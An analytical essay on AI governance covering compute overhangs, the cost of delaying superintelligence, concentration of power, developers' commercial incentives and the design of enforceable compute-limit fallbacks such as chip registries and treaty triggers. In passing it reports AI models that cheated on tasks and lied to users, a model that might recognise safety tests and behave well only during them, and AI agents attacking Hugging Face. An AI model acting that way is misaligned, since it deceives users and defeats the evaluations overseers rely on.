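A compute overhang is a stock of chips much larger than developers are using to train their best models. It can build up if developers stop training while manufacturers keep making chips. Suppose the world's stock triples every year and training stops for two years (both figures are invented). The first developer to resume could then train a model with

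3^2 = 9

times as much compute as the last one. Without the stop, somebody would probably have trained a model of intermediate size in between, and researchers might have found the danger in that one first.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI said it thought the safest path was for AGI to arrive soon and for the "takeoff", the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, to be slow. An early arrival would make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang, but acknowledges that a later arrival might bring safety gains large enough to outweigh this.

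OpenAI then tried to get as many chips as it could. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a venture that planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, and that May it announced the large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. One reader in the LessWrong discussion brought up Altman's fundraising for chip manufacturing and asked why anyone worried about an overhang would speed up chip production. The reader thought a rationalisation after the fact was a good explanation. Another reader was puzzled by the argument itself, because if AGI arrives soon, developers will still be far from using all the compute they could afford, so the overhang should be larger.

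OpenAI has an answer to the charge of inconsistency. Only idle capacity creates an overhang, and a company that trains on its chips as soon as they arrive leaves none idle. But every new data centre makes a future pause more dangerous, so by buying chips OpenAI strengthens its own case against pausing. Its 2023 warning about an overhang also applies to its November 2026 proposal. If developers all stopped at an agreed level of perplexity while their suppliers kept delivering chips, they would build up idle capacity.

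Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts numbers on this danger. Plan A is the scenario in which the US and China hold back AI software from about 2030 while their chip stocks keep growing. Forethought works out from the plan's figures that total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 100 times larger again by 2040. The plan's authors estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about 5 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take

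365 ÷ 5^2 ≈ 15 days

if the deal collapsed in 2033, and 365 ÷ 5^4, or about 14 hours, if it collapsed in 2040. People would have no time to respond to either.

As a remedy, Forethought suggests that we stop building data centres and chip factories and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. This is a stricter compute limit than a cap on training. The overhang argument is therefore a good reason to limit chips as well as training, rather than limiting training while chips accumulate.

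Forethought is unsure that limiting hardware first would be safer overall. Large models can reason in text that people can read, while smaller models of equal ability might have to reason in some internal form that people can't read. Software advances also leak more easily than chips do. Forethought still leans towards limiting hardware first, because governments can easily add chips later if they need to but would find it very hard to get anyone to destroy them.

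### The cost of waiting

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) quantifies this kind of concern. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares humanity to a dying heart patient considering risky surgery, and argues that people who liken AI to Russian roulette overlook the deaths that are already happening without it.

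Bostrom first supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If the new medicine added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33 percent. These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years, and it is longest when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. For many parameter settings, he favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

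The obvious objection to Bostrom's model is that it counts only people who are alive today. Carlsmith thinks that leaving out future generations would be a glaring moral omission in a decision about humanity's whole future. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that he would defend that standpoint only as one part of a fuller moral view, not as the right one overall. His critic there expects people to quote the paper in favour of speed anyway. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads both Bostrom and Amodei as arguing for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

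The case for hurrying is weaker than it looks, even if only people alive today count. To a first approximation, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than the average person's risk of dying that year. Bostrom assumes 40 remaining years of life, which implies a yearly risk of 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 percent. Carlsmith instead divides 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people and gets 0.75 percent. If research were cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points a year, waiting would be worthwhile on Carlsmith's figure but not on Bostrom's. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure is too high but hasn't fully worked out why the two differ. For the survival of civilisation, he uses a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, which strengthens the case for waiting. He expects safety research to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than these yearly rates for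 at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

Growth can be treated in a similar way. Amodei has imagined AI raising economic growth to 10 or 20 percent a year. If growth would otherwise be 3 percent, delaying a rise to 10 percent by one year would leave the economy

1 − 1.03 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 6%

smaller than it would have been, for as long as the fast growth lasted. That is a very large sum of money, but a society can live with being 6 percent poorer.

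A cap on training would also leave existing models in use and free some chips to run them for more people. Carlsmith thinks narrower systems could provide some of the benefits of superintelligence without the same dangers, though he expects the trade-offs to be harsher than advocates of such systems hope.

### Who would hold the power

Carlsmith's biggest worry about slowing AI down is that it could concentrate power. He is not very worried about national regulators, because an AI regulator could approve models without controlling them, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries have no neutral body to do this. An international inspector might need an American company's most valuable research secrets to judge whether its next model was safe, and the US would assume that any Chinese staff would pass them on. Governments could avoid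 the problem by merging their projects, or by letting one country impose limits on the rest, but either would put enormous power in few hands.

Others have the same worry about national rules. Fist and colleagues support only policies that avoid creating a regulator likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models, but wanted it limited to four kinds of risk and protected against political favouritism.

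However, power may also concentrate if nobody limits compute. In January, Amodei imagined AI and chip companies worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes in the trillions, and in June he wrote that it was unsafe to fully trust either governments or companies with AI. Supporters of export controls have a further difficulty, because they already want a government to decide who may buy advanced chips. They can reasonably say that power over foreign buyers is less dangerous to citizens than power over everyone, but then the disagreement is about how much power to grant and how to check it.

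Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, giving the rules an expiry date and making decisions public. Counting chips is also less intrusive than watching researchers. But because algorithms keep improving, he expects a limit on chips alone to work for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer. After that, inspectors would have to police research, and he finds that kind of surveillance much scarier. The danger of abuse therefore grows with the length of the limit and the number of countries it covers.

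### Authors who keep to their subject

Another, more modest reason is that technical authors write about what they know, as in Google DeepMind's agenda and the 2024 plan from Anthropic's research leader. This is a good reason to leave compute limits out of a paper, since an expert on interpretability may know little about designing treaties.

Specialisation in technical work doesn't explain the companies' policy proposals, since Altman and Amodei write at length about geopolitics and both employ specialists in it. A technical plan also needs time to work, and somebody has to say where that time will come from. Authors who don't want to discuss governance can still state how much time they need, as Greenblatt and Larsen did. Carlsmith covers technical work and governance in separate essays of one series, and disagrees with people who want safety researchers to give up technical work and campaign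 for restraint.

### Commercial explanations

Commercial interests may also explain why developers treat compute limits as peripheral, though developers don't give this reason themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he said so. It was preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Developers need compute both to build models and to serve paying customers, so a limit on compute could reduce their income in a way that an extra safety test would not.

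They have also promised to buy a great deal of it. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. At that rate the commitments come to

895 ÷ (4 × 17) ≈ 13 years

of revenue. The company can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, and investors expect that growth to come from better models. A strict limit on total compute might leave Anthropic paying for chips it couldn't use. Under a waiting period or a limit on capability, it could still use them to serve customers, which gives it a financial reason to prefer those rules.

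Hiring could have a similar effect without anyone thinking about money. People who believe that nobody should build frontier AI rarely apply to companies that build it, and some employees who come to believe it later leave. The people who write the plans will therefore tend to think that building it can go well. Amodei gives some indirect evidence of selection at Anthropic, writing that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Such selection favours people who care about safety and think that working at a frontier company is a good way to pursue it. But it doesn't make everyone agree. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July letter on pacing, and Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, wrote one of the most careful defences of restraint.

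Evidence about incentives can show how much weight to give a developer's opinion. Suppose a developer would oppose a compute cap with a probability of 90 percent if caps were a bad idea, and 70 percent if they were a good one (invented figures). Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely, and then heard the developer oppose a cap, should conclude that the chance of caps being a bad idea is

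0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

so the developer's opposition is only very weak evidence. But it says nothing about whether the developer's arguments are correct, and readers can check those for themselves. It also can't show what Amodei or Altman privately believes, because a sincere person and a cynical one would often say the same things in their position. O'Callahan suspects that people look for hidden motives behind the calls for pacing partly because it would be frightening if the concern were genuine.

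A developer's request for a rule is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would cost it money. If a developer had a 30 percent chance of requesting an expensive rule it thought necessary, and a 5 percent chance of requesting one it didn't, the same calculation gives an 86 percent probability that a developer who asks thinks the rule is necessary. Amodei has asked for mandatory outside testing, a government power to block models and a wait before using new models for research, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Its co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The inference is weaker when a rule hurts competitors more than the company asking for it. A company can also sincerely want to be safe and still prefer safety measures that leave its contracts intact.

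Bostrom, Forethought, and Fist and colleagues don't sell access to frontier models, yet between them they worry about delay, overhangs, foreign competition and the misuse of regulation. So these arguments are more than excuses made up by companies. But outsiders disagree with one another about compute limits, and some, like the AI Futures Project, want them. The leading developers' recent proposals for slowing down all leave out compute limits, and commercial incentives would best explain that agreement among developers.

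The timing fits less well, since OpenAI had already dropped its suggestion of limiting compute growth by May 2023, long before Stargate.

### Early limits, unilateral limits and any limit at all

| Argument | Limits it opposes | Limits it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and the countries that refuse | A limit that one company or country adopts alone | One that the main rivals join and can check |
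| The needs of safety research | An early limit | A later one with room for safety research |
| The compute overhang | A limit on training alone, while chip stocks grow | One that also covers chip production |
| The cost of delay | Any limit, and above all an early or long one | A short one while research is quickly reducing the risk |
| The abuse of power | Any enforced limit, and above all a long or worldwide one | A short one with divided oversight |
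| Authors keeping to their subject | None | Any |

Only the harm from delay and the abuse of power count against every compute limit, and both have to be weighed against the danger from AI. Neither Bostrom nor Carlsmith concludes that slowing down is always wrong. The overhang depends on how a limit is designed. Even a limit that every country adopted at the right moment would create an overhang if the chip factories kept running.

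The objection that a limit would come too early is much weaker than it was, because the people who used to make it now want to slow down. Amodei does, and Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The objection to acting alone is still strong. An international agreement would address it, but would also increase the danger of concentrated power, so the broadest agreement isn't necessarily the best one. Still, someone who accepted all six arguments could consistently support a limit of a few years that covered both the US and China, included chip production and left compute for safety research.

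## The objection that these plans have no enforceable fallback

Most arguments against compute limits concern whether governments should impose them now, and do not address what would happen if developers tried to align a very capable model and failed. Critics object that if alignment proves too hard, or the evidence stays unclear, nothing in an alignment-first plan would stop the developer, its competitors or other countries from carrying on. Carlsmith, who favours both serious technical safety work and restraint, thinks opponents of restraint are in effect saying "our plan is to die" for the scenarios in which humanity survives only by holding AI back.

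A fallback is enforceable if someone other than the developer can make it happen. A company can change its promise to pause, even if the promise is sincere.

### What happens when the evidence is bad

| Question | If yes | If no, or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the evidence show that the next model would be safe? | The developer builds it | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Does the developer stop? | Go to question 3 | The developer builds it |
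| 3. Do its competitors at home stop? | Go to question 4 | A competitor builds it |
| 4. Do developers in other countries stop? | Researchers get more time | A foreign developer builds it |

Alignment-first plans put nearly all their effort into establishing that a model is aligned. That conclusion could be wrong, for instance because the model recognised the tests and behaved well during them. A compute fallback wouldn't help much in that case, since nobody would see a reason to use it.

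OpenAI and Anthropic have each said that they would stop in some circumstances if the evidence is bad. If the evidence is unclear, which is probably more likely than clear failure, Anthropic would mostly weigh the risks against the benefits. In both cases, the company itself makes the decision.

Domestic competitors are free to continue. The law Amodei proposed in November would let the government block their training, but Congress has not passed it. Foreign developers are harder to stop, since export controls can only slow them down. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years.

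Everyone has to stop for the plan to gain much time. Suppose that after a clear failure the developer stops with a probability of 80 percent, all its domestic competitors then follow with a probability of 50 percent, and all foreign developers with 30 percent (invented figures). Development stops everywhere with a probability of

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12%

Even if a developer were certain to stop, the total would rise only to 15 percent. An enforceable fallback would mainly improve the other two figures. If those were 90 and 60 percent, the total would be 43 percent.

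### Who presses the objection

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes four ways the world could respond to advanced AI, and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one. In that one, countries first build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use it for a long halt. Scher and colleagues support the pessimism about alignment by pointing to easier problems that developers haven't solved. People could still trick the leading models of 2025 into breaking their rules, and the models sometimes cheated on their tasks and lied to users. This is good evidence that alignment methods were unreliable then, but weaker evidence that they will still be unreliable when it matters most.

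ControlAI's campaign page *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the group's Andrea Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the US and Britain have introduced bills for such a ban.

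MIRI and ControlAI expect alignment to fail, so they want much more than a fallback. Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed can still object that the developers' and alignment-first plans don't cover the case where it fails. Carlsmith's position is close to this.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic outside assessment of whether developers are prepared for this case. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered mostly public evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

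The grade for existential safety covers a company's strategy for controlling AI at or above human level, its monitoring of models used internally, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. A good strategy would include clear criteria for halting development. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) got an F. On the institute's scale, a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans, and an F means no credible strategy.

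These were the worst grades of any area. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. These three did better than the rest on existential safety, mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers. The institute found that none of the three had an explicit strategy to ensure it could align or control AGI, and that no company had published a numerical limit on the risk of failure. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the previous edition gave Meta, DeepSeek and xAI some of the worst possible grades.

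The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would" put development on hold, then that its response "may involve" doing so, and then removed the language. In April 2026, Meta changed its response at the critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The developers' calls in June for an option to pause didn't make up for these changes, because they left the option's main terms undefined.

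The letter grades call for some caution. The institute organised a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and one indicator in another area records whether each company endorsed it. Two of the graders, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are well known for warning about extinction. A company can also get a bad grade for saying little in public. Z.ai, for example, told the institute that it has an internal strategy. The evidence behind the grades predates the autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI accepted embedded evaluators and held back some of their own work. The weakened promises are more solid evidence than the grades, since anyone can compare the old and new wording.

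### The parts of a compute fallback

A compute fallback starts with a chip registry, which records who owns advanced chips and where they are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners would declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Officials would check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use. They might visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as a large data centre, to check that nobody had secretly converted one into a data centre. They could also interview the technicians who install cooling systems.

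The registered chips must then be kept where inspectors can monitor them. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work, but only in data centres with tamper-proof cameras and limits on how fast data can enter or leave. These limits make it harder to combine several sites into one large cluster. Inspectors must also be able to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. For now, this probably requires people with continuing physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that mechanisms built into the chips will eventually make these checks possible with fewer visits.

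Governments would have to agree in advance on a trigger, such as a score on a capability test, a failure of the tools that monitor models, or a serious incident. A trigger that required proof of danger would probably never go off, since most of the evidence so far is ambiguous. But if every ambiguous result set it off, development would stop all the time, and people would soon ignore the trigger. As a compromise, ambiguous evidence could cause a short automatic stop, which an authority would then have to extend or lift. Carlsmith warns against demanding near-certainty before development resumes, because waiting also has risks.

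Somebody must have the power to order the stop. Within one country, this could be a regulator whose orders the courts enforce. The treaty draft gives the power to an Executive Council, supported by a technical body. The council begins with the US and China and can admit other members.

Finally, each country needs to verify that the others have stopped. Besides inspections, Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the US and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would make cheating much harder but would also give a foreign government power over a large part of a country's economy.

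### The treaty draft as a contrast

The draft contains most of these parts, but it would halt development first and leave the safety research for afterwards, so it isn't a fallback. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The model from the opening section, at 3.6 × 10^25, used 36 times the limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, exceeded it. The draft would also ban research into better general-purpose AI, and the halt could last for decades.

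Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They also say that adopting it would mean giving up useful AI and the US lead, and would risk exposing secrets to inspectors. In 2025 they believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such advance could come with little warning. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author argues that similar measures already exist in arms control, but doesn't claim that this one would be easy.

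A fallback requires less agreement than immediate restrictions, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on what they would do if a particular test went badly. But it would need almost the same registry, inspectors and verification equipment, which take time to build.

### Whether governments could add a fallback later

The most natural reply is that governments can build a fallback once they have better evidence that they need it. Whether this works depends on how much warning they get and how long the fallback takes to build.

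Nobody knows how much warning there will be. Anthropic's early policy gives a rough idea, because it aimed to raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of danger. At the growth rate in Google DeepMind's agenda, 11.3 times a year, this leaves

ln 6 ÷ ln 11.3 ≈ 0.74 years

or about nine months. If AI made progress four times as fast, it would leave a little over two months. Both figures assume that the test works and that governments act on the day they hear the result. They were slower than that in 2026. More than four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the US still had no federal law on training frontier models.

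Scher and colleagues provide a schedule for locating chips. Their figures for training time assume that each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Cluster size | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Date by which officials register all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |

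In each row, officials find the cluster shortly before it could finish a forbidden run. But a cluster of 100,000 chips could finish one in less than three hours, so inspectors would already have to be on site. The schedule also assumes that before the first day, governments are tracking every cluster above 1,000 chips, have trained the inspectors, and have prepared buildings for chips that have to move.

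Without this preparation, the fallback takes much longer. Alexander's account of Plan A allows another year or two to develop monitoring equipment. Adding the 100 days for registration gives about 15 to 27 months, not counting negotiations. Inspectors working in person could start sooner with a cruder system. But if governments started building the fallback only after the alarm, they would probably miss a nine-month deadline. A prepared fallback could cover every cluster above 1,000 chips in ten days. These are rough estimates, but the difference is so large that the prepared fallback would probably still be faster under better ones.

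Waiting also makes the fallback harder to build. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters. Meanwhile, countries may build secret data centres, and chips keep spreading. The draft estimates that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

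### Whether it would work against better algorithms

Another reply is that there's no point in preparing a fallback that more efficient algorithms will defeat. Scher and colleagues accept the premise. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would fall to a single chip after

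ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

It would take one year at the 16-fold rate, the low end of MIRI's later range, so the draft also restricts research.

Better algorithms are a strong argument against a permanent halt based on chips alone, but a weaker one against a fallback meant to gain a year or two. A hidden cluster with better algorithms would first have to reproduce what the leading models could already do, while the companies with the largest clusters, which pose the most immediate danger, would have stopped. Better algorithms also make delay more harmful, because if a fallback can work for only a few years, governments lose part of that time by starting to build it late.

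### Whether voluntary pauses or the law would be enough

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed that developers will sometimes stop without being forced to. They cost money and are evidence of good faith. But the two delays whose lengths the companies disclosed lasted only two and six weeks, and no rival had to stop as well. If alignment failed, a company might have to stay stopped for years while others overtook it. The 2026 delays provide very little evidence about whether any company would do that, and the weakened promises are a reason for doubt.

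Legal power to block training is the best substitute. A regulator wouldn't need a chip registry to send an order to the few American companies at the frontier. The government can also act quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds in June 2026, within days of its release. The department used existing export-control powers and later lifted the restrictions. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request.

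Both cases were about who could use a finished model. A company under such an order would still have the model and could use it to build the next one. A regulator trying to stop training would need to know what the company was running, and embedded evaluators could probably report that. With evaluators in place, the US could have a domestic fallback within months of passing a clear statute, and chip controls would add fairly little.

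An American order has no force in China, however, and the Chinese government could not tell whether American companies had obeyed it. Legal power is therefore a possible answer to question 3 in the table but not to question 4. If the US relied on legal power alone, it would gain about six months, which is what Scher and colleagues expect from a pause by one country. That is worth having and might allow some alignment research. Gaining more time requires a way for each country to check how the other is using its chips.

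### Preparing the means without using them

Governments could build the means to stop AI development without using them, a middle option between imposing a limit now and hoping never to need one. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong. MIRI's Malo Bourgon made a similar argument to Canadian parliamentarians, according to openparliament.ca. He conceded that "we certainly don't have the political will" for an agreement to stop, but wanted the technical, legal and institutional ability to make and enforce one. He also said an off switch needn't shut down all AI development.

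An alignment-first plan with such a fallback would still be alignment-first. Developers could train whatever they liked until the fallback was triggered, so compute would remain secondary for as long as alignment worked.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the world will need a halt to survive, and that preparation raises the chance of the halt succeeding from 10 to 50 percent (invented figures). Preparation then reduces the risk of catastrophe by

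0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4 percentage points

This would justify far more than the 50 or so people now working on verification. It also shows why someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed can still want the fallback.

The most serious risk is that a government could misuse the system. A registry reveals who has large amounts of computing power, and a remote switch lets someone take it away. Governments could reduce this risk by building the registry and training inspectors first, then adding the switches only after agreeing who would control them. Some developers might also take more risks because they expected the system to prevent a disaster. Politicians may wait too long to use it, as ControlAI would argue, but they would find it even harder to stop development if they couldn't check whether anyone had obeyed.

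Some of the preparation has begun. The Chip Security Act would give the US a way to learn whether anyone had diverted exported chips, but it would not create a register of chips inside the country. The new hotline between the US and China is also on Scher and colleagues' list of useful early steps, along with research into on-chip monitoring, trial inspections and sharing the locations of large data centres. It makes sense to start with the monitoring equipment, since it will take time to develop.

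Developers could do part of this without waiting for a law. Scher and colleagues suggest that companies expecting an agreement install the cameras and bandwidth limits in advance, so that inspectors would only have to check them. A company could add these to its next data centre at little cost compared with the chips. It could also publish which test results would make it want governments to order everyone to stop.
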